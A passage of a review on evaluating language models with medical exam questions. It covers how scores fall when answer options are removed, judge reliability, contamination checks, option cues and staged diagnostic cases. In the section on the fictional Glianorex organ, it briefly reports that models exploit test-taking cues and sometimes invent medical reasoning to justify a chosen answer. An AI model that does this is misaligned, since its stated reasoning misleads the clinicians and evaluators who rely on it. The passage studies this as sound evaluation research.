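The larger model from each provider led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the answer choices and 13.4 points without them. The lead grew in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. This matters to hospitals that keep patient data on their own computers, where only a small model may fit.

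The evidence that removing the options widens the gap between larger and smaller models is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop. It comes from six pairs, and the p-value rises from .025 to .068 under the stricter of two corrections for running many tests. The paper also reports that the widening disappears when the gap is measured in odds instead of percentage points. With the options, the larger models averaged 87.3% and the smaller ones 77.3%, so the larger models' odds of a correct answer were about twice as high. Without the options, the averages were 57.6% and 44.2%, and the odds were about 1.7 times as high. Scores near 100% leave little room for a difference in points, so part of the widening comes from the scale.

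The two largest drops belong to MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, Google's medical models. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the answer choices. Another possible explanation, based on the token counts, is that models reasoned less when the options were removed. Without the options, the MedGemma models used about 200 tokens per question, including the question itself, so they can have done little reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest drop, went from about 5,700 tokens per question with the options to 530 without them. Llama 3.1 8B, which received the same prompts, went only from about 1,690 to 390. The runs with the options also included PubMedQA's longer texts, so the counts are not strictly comparable. But for Qwen 3.5 9B at least, the amount of reasoning seems to have changed along with the format.

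Two other studies contradict the idea that medical training increases dependence on the options. In *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2025) introduced OpenMedQA, 1,272 MedQA questions that the language model DeepSeek-R1 rephrased for use without options. They tested seven models, including two medical models called Aloe, built from Llama 3.1. Aloe 8B and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored similarly with the options (64.7% and 63.7%), but without them Aloe fell by 11.7 points and Llama by 29.8. The 70-billion-parameter versions both scored 79.7% with the options, and again Aloe fell less, by 14.7 points against 19.3. These comparisons are the most informative on this point because each medical model has a general counterpart of the same size and origin.

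The other study, by Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, included MedGemma itself. They tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases, and average accuracy fell from 76.9% with the options to 57.0% without them. On the MedQA cases, the two MedGemma models had the smallest drops of the seven. MedGemma 27B lost 11.1 points there, compared with 35.9 on MedQA in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal.

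The cases in Fang and colleagues' study were all about diagnosis and may have been better suited to an open format. That alone would not explain the difference, because GPT-OSS 20B, which was also tested in both studies, lost about as much on MedQA in one (27.5 points) as in the other (23.3). The large MedGemma drops are therefore probably due more to how Nananukul and Kejriwal ran those models than to medical training.

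### The check on the judge

A score on open-ended questions also depends on the grader. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models they tested. They gave it each response along with the question and the text of the correct option, and it returned a verdict with a short reason.

They hired an independent expert, a licensed veterinarian, to review 25 of the judge's acceptances and 25 of its rejections. The expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts and called the other one borderline. In that case, the judge had accepted DNA damage in general as an answer when the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. In a simple mechanical check, the judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one.

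The expert saw the judge's verdict and reason before rating them, which may have encouraged agreement. The sample is also small, so even with no mistakes among 25 rejections, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as about 11%. Correcting errors at that rate would raise the mean open score by less than six points, so wrong rejections of this kind could explain only a small part of the drop.

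The effect of strict grading is less clear. Nananukul and Kejriwal mention a comparison with a more lenient rubric and released that rubric's text, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives scores under it. A lenient grader might accept an answer that is correct but less specific than the key, as with DNA damage.

In two other studies, the judge was more lenient than human experts. Two physicians reviewed a sample of open answers for Fang and colleagues and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared a different judge with medical experts on 743 answers. The judge accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220. If judges are generally too lenient, the published open scores are too high and the real format gap is wider than reported.

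### Whether the models had seen the questions

These exam questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by reversing the task. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original.

Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, on 9.3%. A model can succeed without remembering the question, for example by guessing from four heart valve defects that the question is about a murmur. The success rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model recalled the question in this test, and the true figure may be far lower.

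Models answered more accurately on the questions they could reconstruct. They averaged 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the rest when given the options, and 62.9% and 48.4% without them. The gap may reflect difficulty rather than familiarity, because an easy question may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the association between reconstruction and accuracy disappeared (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no association).

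The same figures show that memorised answer letters are unlikely to explain the format gap. A model that had memorised the letters would have an advantage on familiar questions only when the options were shown, so its score should drop most on the questions it could reconstruct. The average drop was smaller on those questions (25.5 points) than on the others (32.6 points).

Nananukul and Kejriwal added two controls. In the first, two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and neither found any reconstruction with a distinctive detail from the original. These results are weak evidence against memory, because the models had been instructed to write a minimal question and not to invent details about the patient.

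The second control was a better test. Each model received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete the rest word for word. In one version the prompt named the benchmark, which should help a model that had memorised it. The completions overlapped little with the original text in either version, scoring 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 in 2,160 without it.

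These results give no sign that the models had memorised the questions word for word. A model could still have read a paraphrase of a question, or a student's explanation of the answer, and learned the fact without being able to reproduce the text.

### People without options, and models without the question

Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) had already made a paired comparison with older models in *It is Too Many Options*. They built FreeMedQA, a benchmark of free-response medical questions that each have a multiple-choice version, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. Accuracy averaged 39.43 points lower on the free-response versions. The preprint came out in March 2025, and Scientific Reports published the study that November as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

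Singh and colleagues also tested people, whose scores fell by 22.29 points when the answer choices were removed. A drop of that size is therefore compatible with the kind of medical knowledge that people have. The models lost 17 points more than people did, which is harder to reconcile with a claim that they know medicine as people do. The comparison is rough, because a group that scores higher with the answer choices has more points to lose.

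Researchers in medical education call the help that answer options give "cueing". It is one reason for their interest in very short written answers, which Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) review in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*. Researchers disagree about how much cueing matters. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who acknowledge cueing but conclude that the format influences what an exam measures less than people tend to think. It also cites Sam and colleagues, who argue that students learn to exclude wrong options by practising past papers, and that this skill does not help them diagnose patients. A lower average in the open format does not resolve the disagreement, because an open exam can lower everyone's score and still rank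 the candidates in much the same order, as it did with the twelve models.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues hid more and more of the question while leaving the options visible. With the whole question hidden, GPT-4o still chose the correct option 37.34% of the time. The three models averaged 6.70 points above chance, which would be 25% if every question had four options. When the options were hidden too, all three scored near zero.

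This masking test shows that models can sometimes pick the right answer without reading anything about the patient, so medical reasoning about the case can't explain that part of the score. But this advantage over chance is 6.70 points, which is small compared with the 39.43-point drop when the options are removed. Most of the benefit of the options probably comes from using them together with the question, for example when a model has learned only enough about a disease to recognise its name, or can use the case details to rule out two of the four answers. Some of that ability is medical knowledge, though not enough to produce the answer without the options.

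Calculation problems make this kind of help easier to see, because a wrong number can be close to a right one. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares the options models chose with the values they computed for the same problems. When a computed value was far from correct, the model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version, chose the nearest option, and received full credit. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result was not on the list.

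### Why the gap differs between studies

The average drop was 39 points in FreeMedQA, 31 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, 20 in Fang and colleagues' study and 17 in OpenMedQA. The choice of questions seems to explain part of this range. Nananukul and Kejriwal found an average drop of 35.6 points on a general sample of MedMCQA questions, while Fang and colleagues found a drop of 14.1 on 174 MedMCQA questions that all asked for a diagnosis. The two studies tested different sets of models, but both included GPT-OSS 20B and MedGemma 27B, whose scores fell much less on the diagnosis questions. Diagnosis questions usually still make sense without the answer choices, unlike many general questions.

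However, well-chosen questions do not guarantee high scores on open-ended tests. Lasik and colleagues kept only Polish exam questions that a reader could answer from the text alone. The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1% on these questions without options and 75.1% on the full exams with options. The full exams also contain other questions, so the 12-point difference does not isolate the effect of removing the options.

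Grading also differed. Fang and colleagues gave their judge the original options but not the key, and it picked the option that the free answer best matched. A vague answer could therefore receive credit if it was closer to the right option than to the others. In OpenMedQA, DeepSeek-R1 rephrased the questions, judged the answers and was also one of the seven models tested. It had the smallest drop, 6.6 points, and Bayarri-Planas and colleagues warn that its role as judge may have biased this result. Rephrasing also makes the comparison between formats less exact, since the wording of the question changes too.

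Despite these differences, every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal, Fang and colleagues, and Bayarri-Planas and colleagues tested in both formats did worse without the options. All three teams used multiple-choice exam questions and kept the correct option as the reference answer. Their open-ended scores therefore measure how often a model gives the examiner's answer, though a physician might prefer one that the examiner never listed.

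These studies also leave out many of the strongest systems. None measured the format gap for a Claude or Gemini model. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude models only as judge and auditor, and Lasik and colleagues note that they left out flagship commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model with a published gap, had the smallest drop of the twelve, so stronger models may lose less. But it still failed to produce the expected answer to about a third of the questions.

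## Finding out why the score fell

When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices from medical exam questions, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The fall alone does not show that the models lack medical knowledge. With the options, they may have guessed correctly or picked up clues from the wording. Without the options, some questions may have no single right answer, and writing an answer may take skills that have little to do with medicine. An evaluator can test each explanation with a suitable control.

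### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options on the rest. Its expected accuracy with the options is

p = k + (1 − k)/n,

and solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

With p = 0.823 and n = 4, k is 0.573/0.75, or 0.764. If blind guessing explained the whole drop, the models would have scored about 76% without the options. They scored 51%, so guessing explains about 6 points of the 31-point drop.

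That calculation assumes that the models know 76% of the answers. If they know only the 50.9% they can produce unaided, they have more questions left to guess on, and lucky guesses add 0.491 × 0.25, or about 12 points. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, build this second assumption into a measure they call exploitation. It is the advantage that remains after the open score has been raised by the guesses the model could have made:

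E = (closed accuracy − 1/n) − open accuracy × (1 − 1/n).

For the medical questions, E is 0.573 − 0.382, or about 19 points. So even the assumption that attributes the most to guessing leaves more than half of the fall unexplained.

The two scores also show how much the options help on questions the models failed without them. The models failed 49.1% of the questions in the open form. If a model that can produce an answer will also pick it from a list, then they got 31.4% of all the questions right only with the options, or about 64% of the ones they had failed. If they sometimes got a question right only in the open form, the share is higher. Blind guessing would give 25%, and a model that could always rule out two of the four options would get 50%. The options must therefore help by more than allowing lucky guesses, but these scores cannot show how.

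### Clues in the options

The right option may differ from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to the question. For example, it may be longer or more carefully qualified. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another.

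This classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. It scored 39% on MMLU, the older four-option benchmark that MMLU-Pro was built from, where chance is 25%. After correcting for guessing, the classifier could identify about 34% of the answers in MMLU-Pro and 19% in MMLU from the options alone. Adding options made the clues stronger, probably because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro in a different style from the people who wrote the right ones.

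These results show that right and wrong options are statistically different, but not that a model taking the test uses the difference. The classifier had learned the patterns from the answer keys of other questions in the same benchmark. Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that also sees the question may work from it and ignore the clues in the options.

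Tests that prompt a model with only the options have a similar weakness. The prompt in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), for example, states that the model has no access to the question and should use any strategy necessary. The resulting score shows what a model can do when it has only the options.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gave three recent models only the options from medical exam questions, and the models typically scored 40–50%, where chance is 25%. The older models in the masking experiment by Singh and colleagues averaged less than 7 points above chance. But some of the recent models' success may come from medical knowledge, since a model that can infer the question from its options may also know the answer.

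Researchers disagree about whether long reasoning helps models answer from the options alone. In tests by Raman and colleagues, every model trained to reason before answering did better at this than every model without such training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a different pattern on 400 legal questions that had passed a screening for this problem. GPT-5.6 answered 52.4% correctly without seeing the question. DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per question and scored 23.1%, about chance level. A third model, which normally answered at once, rose only from 34.3% to 38.8% when told to reason first, a change within noise.

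The legal result also shows that screening questions against one model does not protect them from the next model. Chandak and colleagues found something similar when they tested a classifier they had trained on GoldenSwag, a subset of the HellaSwag benchmark that its developers had selected to be harder to answer from the options alone. The classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

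A more direct control is to remove the right answer. For a four-option test, Raman and colleagues replaced the right option with a "none of the above" placeholder in a quarter of the questions and replaced a wrong option in the rest. When the models saw only the options, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. This suggests they had relied partly on the presence of the right answer. But they also chose the placeholder 56% of the time, though it was right only 25% of the time, so the change removed a clue but also introduced a new bias.

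Raman and colleagues also checked whether models worked out a wrong answer and then chose the option nearest to it. This happened on about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only when given the options, so most of the advantage had some other source.

### Questions that need their options

While preparing two benchmarks for open-ended use, Chandak and colleagues measured how many questions are underspecified without their answer options. For MMLU-Pro, a language model first rated about 12,000 questions on whether they could be answered without the options, and a strict threshold left about 5,500. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether each question was specific enough and had a unique answer, and 493 passed. Of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 126 passed.

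The filtering removed more than half of the questions, including many from law, psychology and history. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and engineering, where answers are often numbers, so the filtered benchmark supports a narrower claim than the original.

Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter their 2,576 questions, so underspecified ones may explain part of their result. Suppose that a share u of the questions is unanswerable without the options, that every model fails all of these, and that removing the options does not lower accuracy on the rest. Suppose also that the models are equally accurate on both kinds of question when given the options. Mean open accuracy would then be (1 − u) × 82.3%, which equals 50.9% when u is about 38%. Unanswerable questions at that rate would therefore explain the whole fall.

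GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model, answered 65.9% of the questions correctly without options, so u, the share that were unanswerable without them, can be at most about 34%. If u were that high, all the correct open answers would fall within the other 65.9% of the questions, and the models would average 50.9/65.9, or 77%, on those. That is only about 5 points below their average with the options, and blind guessing could account for the difference.

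The published scores allow the same calculation for each benchmark. The last three columns are calculated here under the assumptions just given.

| Benchmark | Mean with options | Mean without options | Unanswerable share that would explain the fall | Largest share the best model allows | Gap left at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 33% | 24% | 10 points |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 47% | 48% | none |
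| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 36% | 33% | 4 points |
| All three | 82.3% | 50.9% | 38% | 34% | 5 points |

Underspecification could explain the whole drop on MedMCQA, whose short questions often depend on their answer options. On MedQA, it would leave about 10 points unexplained, and correcting the score for guessing removes only about 4 of those.

These figures are bounds. Nobody has counted the unanswerable questions in this set, but their true share is probably well below the 34% limit. At that limit, GPT-5.6 Luna would have answered every answerable question correctly without options, although it scored only 89.8% with them. If it had also scored 89.8% on the answerable questions without options, the unanswerable share would be about 27%, and the average gap on the answerable questions would be about 13 points.

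The limit is also less strict than it looks, because a model can match the key on an underspecified question by luck. CRISPR is the best-known gene-editing tool, so a model asked to name one will probably match the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a language model audit the keys of 612 questions, and it upheld doubts about 125 of them. But that model had the answer options, so it could not detect questions that are underspecified only when the options are removed.

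Other medical studies give very different estimates. After Lasik and colleagues filtered their Polish exam questions, medical experts still discarded 167 of 1,200 samples as invalid questions. Cocchieri and colleagues filtered questions and also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the final sentence of each, leaving the patient description unchanged. For example, "Which step is the most direct necessary component of relaxation?" became "What is the most direct necessary component of relaxation?" GPT-4.1 classified only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions as impossible to convert. About 3,000 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions remained.

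The format gap was small on these repaired questions, and for some models it reversed. GPT-5-mini scored 85.8% without options and 90.6% on its best multiple-choice version. Llama3-Med42-8B, a small medical model, scored 72.0% without options, higher than on any multiple-choice version. MedGemma 4B scored 69.9%, compared with 38.8% in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal.

Rewording does not explain all of this. Cocchieri and colleagues also included easier questions from MMLU and graded more generously. One judge matched each answer to the closest option, and a second could accept an answer that matched none of the options. A medical expert who reviewed 200 of the second judge's decisions found about 81% fully correct. Still, the contrast shows how much the size of a format gap depends on the way researchers convert and grade the questions.

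Outside medicine, models still score lower without answer options, even when questions have a unique answer. On the filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. Mathematics is a cleaner control because a problem with one numerical answer is specific without options, and a program can check the result. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark with and without options. The model scored much higher with options, and of the problems it got right in only one form, 85% were right in the multiple-choice form.

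### Surface cues and unstable answers

A model that relies on surface features of a question should do well even when there is no knowledge to apply. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested this with a fictional organ, the Glianorex. They had language models write textbooks about it and multiple-choice questions in English and French. No model could have studied the organ's diseases or treatments, yet the models averaged 64%. Physicians scored 27%, about what random guessing among four options would give.

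Griot and colleagues examined how the models reached their answers and found that the models often used shallow cues and test-taking strategies, and sometimes invented medical reasoning to justify a choice. Physicians have medical knowledge and did far worse, so general medical knowledge probably explains little of the models' score.

It is harder to say how much of a score on a real exam comes from the same source. Language models wrote both the textbooks and the questions, and other language models may recognise what such text tends to treat as correct. The options in MMLU-Pro suggest that machine-written wrong answers are easier to spot, while human examiners have spent decades removing obvious clues from licensing questions. The 64% shows that a model can score well without the relevant knowledge, but not that 64% of a MedQA score is spurious.

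Another sign of reliance on the surface is an answer that changes when only the presentation does. Cocchieri and colleagues put each medical question to a model in seven versions. One was the original and one was open-ended. The other five put the right answer in position D, removed the option letters, used Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, or replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options". They then computed two measures:

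- ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions.
- ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, whether right or wrong.

GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the versions, but its ReAcc was only 58.0% and its ReCon 62.8%. MedGemma 4B averaged 52.1%, with a ReAcc of 3.3% and a ReCon of 6.2%. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high accuracy hides low reliability and that medical training does not improve reliability.

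A single hard version can cause a low ReAcc, because the measure cannot exceed the score on the hardest version. GPT-5-mini scored lowest, at 64.1%, on the version without the right answer. Its ReAcc was 58.0%, so about nine in ten of the questions it answered correctly in that version were also answered correctly in every other version. If its errors had been independent across the versions, ReAcc would have been only about 30% (0.844 to the seventh power). GPT-5-mini was therefore fairly stable when the numbering or order of the options changed, and much less so when it had to reject all the substantive options.

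MedGemma 4B scored 5.9% on its worst version, so its ReAcc of 3.3% also mostly reflects one alteration. Scores on the separate versions are more useful for diagnosing failures than the combined figure. They show whether a model fails when the letters change, which has nothing to do with medicine, or when it must notice that every listed treatment is wrong, which a physician should be able to do.

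The three models that scored 40–50% from the options alone had a ReAcc below 10% in that test. Their choices were much less stable without the question than with it, so their answers to full questions must have depended largely on the question.

Lasik and colleagues altered Polish medical exams in four ways, one of which was to remove the options. The other three kept the material in view:

- Some exam questions list several statements and offer combinations of them as options. The altered version asks the model to identify every correct statement.
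- Options such as "answers C and D are correct" disappear, and the model must select all the correct answers itself.
- A statement that none of the answers is correct replaces the right option.

On these three alterations, the score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. A fall as large as the one Nananukul and Kejriwal found can therefore occur even when the text still contains the relevant facts, so recalling an answer from memory cannot be the only difficulty.

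Part of this fall comes from the scoring. The original questions had five options, so lucky guesses probably contributed between 6 and 11 points to the model's average of 77.3%. A blind guess at the correct subset of five statements would almost never succeed. The new rule also gives no partial credit, so a model with a 90% chance of judging each of five statements correctly, independently of the others, will get the whole set right only 59% of the time.

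When "none" replaces the right option, a model can do well simply by favouring "none". MediPhi, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the altered Polish exams while every other model got worse. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to this tendency. To detect it, an evaluator needs questions that offer "none" as a wrong answer, as in the design by Raman and colleagues.

Memorised exams probably don't explain the Polish results. Lasik and colleagues tested six models for signs of exposure to exam questions from 2015, 2020 and 2026. Estimated exposure was limited, and it was no lower for the 2026 exams, which the models had the least opportunity to see.

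### Extra demands of the open task

Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone knows or can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A child may understand a story but fail a test about it because the instructions are too long. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies this distinction to AI. He argues that a machine's failure may come from the conditions of the test, and that fair comparisons should put similar constraints on people and machines.

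*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests the idea directly. In one comparison, models either wrote an answer or chose between supplied ones. Models did worse on the more demanding version of a task, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. On this view, some of the gap between formats reflects the difficulty of producing an answer, and a small model's score on open-ended questions understates its capabilities.

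An open-ended medical question tests more than medical knowledge. The model also has to infer whether the examiner wants a disease, a mechanism or a drug, and how specific to be. If it answers "a beta blocker" when the answer key lists propranolol, it can lose the mark even if it has the relevant medical knowledge. In a multiple-choice version, the options show both what kind of answer is wanted and how specific it should be.

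But closed questions make extra demands too. In early trials for *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models lost marks for correct choices that were badly formatted. Small models and medical models made this mistake more often, though even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers therefore wrote a grading program that accepts the option's letter, its text or both.

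Such demands can lower scores considerably. Lasik and colleagues compared an older prompt, which contained a sample answer, with a simpler one that also restricted the output to valid answers where possible. The average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on the same unaltered exams. A researcher who had compared the 16.8% with a higher score on open-ended questions could have concluded that the model knows answers it cannot recognise among the options. The same effect may help explain why small models did better without options in the study by Cocchieri and colleagues.

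The competence argument can become untestable, because its defender can blame any failure on the demands of the test. The defender should have to name the demand and predict that the score will recover when an evaluator removes it. For example, if the problem is that the model cannot tell what kind of answer is wanted, adding "name one drug" to the question should raise the score, and if it doesn't, that explanation has failed.

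Whether a demand is extra also depends on the claim being tested. Naming a disease without a list of options belongs in a test of whether a model can diagnose patients, but less clearly in a test of whether it "encodes" medical knowledge.

Research on human exams suggests that multiple-choice and open-ended questions can measure the same thing. Rodriguez (2003), in *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, combined 56 correlations from 29 studies in which people took both kinds of test, and corrected them for measurement error. The correlations varied widely, but their average was close to 1 when both formats used the same question text. The average was lower when the questions differed, especially when the open-ended test used essays.

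A correlation near 1 shows only that the two formats rank people in nearly the same order. Rodriguez's result therefore supports using either format to compare candidates, but it does not show that someone who scores 80% when given options can produce 80% of the answers without them.

The result also doesn't automatically carry over to models. People who sit the same exam have mostly had similar training, while developers train models in different ways, some of which may favour one format. The ranking of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models changed little without the answer options. The ranking changed more on Chandak and colleagues' filtered benchmarks, where several commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, and some open-weight models, such as a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, moved down. Chandak and colleagues think the commercial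 models may gain because their developers optimise them for conversation.

### A design that separates the causes

The controls can be combined in one experiment. The evaluator first has experts answer each question without seeing its options, and keeps the questions on which they independently reach the same answer. This removes most underspecified questions before any model takes the test. Every model then answers every remaining question under five conditions, with the same allowance for reasoning in each:

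| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain open | The question alone |
| Guided open | The question and the kind of answer required, such as "name one drug" |
| Answer first | The question alone, then the options once it has committed to an answer; it replies with a letter and no further reasoning |
| Options first | The question and options together, with reasoning allowed |
| Options only | The options without the question |

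The format gap is the score in the options-first condition minus the score in the plain open condition, and it splits into three steps. The rise from plain to guided open measures how many points the model loses by not knowing what kind of answer the examiner wants. The rise from guided open to answer first comes from guessing, recognizing the right option at a glance, and seeing options that settle a difference in wording or detail. The rise from answer first to options first measures what the model gains by reasoning about the options.

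A hypothetical model scores 51% in the plain open condition, 58% in the guided one, 70% when it sees the options only after answering, and 82% when it has them from the start. The 31-point gap splits into steps of 7, 12 and 12. Blind guessing on the 42% of questions it missed in the guided condition could account for up to 10.5 points of the second step. If the claim is about medical knowledge, the first 7 points would be a fault of the test. The last 12 would count against a claim that the model can produce the answers unaided, because it needed to work from the list.

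Raman and colleagues ran most of these conditions on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, few of them medical. They found that multiple choice remained a good guide to open performance as long as models reasoned before seeing the options. When large models could also reason about the options, they did much better than in free text. Raman and colleagues checked free-text answers with a program rather than a model judge, so strict grading may have widened the gaps.

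The answer-first condition is difficult to run on models that always reason before replying, because they can rework the problem once they see the options. Reasoning can be switched off in the Qwen3 models, so Raman and colleagues could let them reason about the question and then make them choose an option immediately. Their scores fell more under this restriction than those of any model without reasoning training, after adjusting for how well each model could do from the options alone.

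The options-only condition is separate from the three steps and tests whether the options contain clues that work without the question. A score near chance would rule out such clues. A high score would show that they exist, and the evaluator could then check whether the model's advantage in the options-first condition is larger on the questions it can answer from the options alone. If the advantage is just as large on the other questions, the clues are probably not the main source of that advantage.

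Physicians should also take the test to provide a human baseline for each step. Each form of a question should go to a different group, so that nobody sees the same question twice.

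## Cases that unfold in steps or in conversation

Removing the answer options changes how a model must reply, but it still receives the whole case at once. Whoever wrote the vignette already knew the diagnosis and chose which facts to include. A doctor starts with a complaint and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Staged cases test some of these decisions.

An evaluator can present a written case in steps by first showing the system only a short opening. In a fixed sequence, the system gets the next part after each answer, regardless of what the answer was. In an interactive case, the system gets only the information it asks for, usually from a language model with access to the case file. The evaluator can score every step or only the final diagnosis.

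*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. One AI system asked about sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a toxic alcohol panel, and reached the right diagnosis at an estimated cost of $795. OpenAI's o3 model, given a simple prompt, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. A complete vignette would probably have mentioned the sanitiser, so neither system would have needed to think of asking about it.

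Nori and colleagues list errors that a complete vignette can hide, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, anchoring on a first idea and ordering tests indiscriminately. A case presented in a fixed sequence exposes fewer of these errors than an interactive one. It can show whether a system revises its diagnosis when given new facts, but not whether it would have asked for them.

### CRAFT-MD: the same cases as text and as conversation

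Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, an early interactive design, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. They used 2,000 diagnostic vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. A language model played the patient, using the vignette and instructions to answer in everyday language, one sentence at a time, without volunteering information. The model under test asked one question at a time until it gave a final diagnosis.

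GPT-4 graded the free-text diagnoses. It accepted synonyms but rejected any answer that named several diseases or was more specific than the answer key. The researchers ran every case five times, as a vignette and as a conversation, with and without four answer options.

| Model | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
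| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4 lost 55.6 points between the easiest condition and the hardest. Removing the answer options accounts for 33 to 36 of those points, and presenting the case as a conversation accounts for 19 to 22, depending on which change is made first.

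Two further conditions help explain why accuracy fell in conversation. In one, the model diagnosed from the patient's opening statement alone. In the other, it diagnosed from a single paragraph in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten everything the patient said. Without answer options, GPT-4 scored 13.3% from the opening statement, 26.4% after asking its own questions and 27.2% from the rewritten paragraph. Asking questions therefore helped, but gathering the answers in one place added almost nothing. Most of the remaining 21-point difference from the full vignette probably comes from facts that never came up in the conversation, though the rewriting may also have lost some details.

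Facts were missing partly because GPT-4 sometimes took incomplete histories. Dermatologists reviewed 45 of its conversations about skin disease and judged that it had taken a complete relevant history in 71% of them. It had gathered enough for an expert to name a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%. The study design also contributed. Some vignettes contained examination findings and laboratory results, but GPT-4 was prompted to ask about age, sex, symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, and had no separate way to examine the patient or order a test.

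Dermatologists scored 86% on the skin vignettes with answer options and 87% without them, so specialists don't need the options for cases in their own field. The comparison used only complete vignettes, so it doesn't show how much dermatologists' accuracy would drop in conversation.

The models in the table date from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current systems. The method of splitting up the loss still applies to any model.

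### What counts as a failure in staged cases

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case follows a fixed sequence from differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the symptoms) to testing, final diagnosis and management, with some miscellaneous questions. The models could see the earlier questions and their own answers, and they did not have to request any information.

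Models failed most on the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and least on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" and cannot be trusted in frontline decisions.

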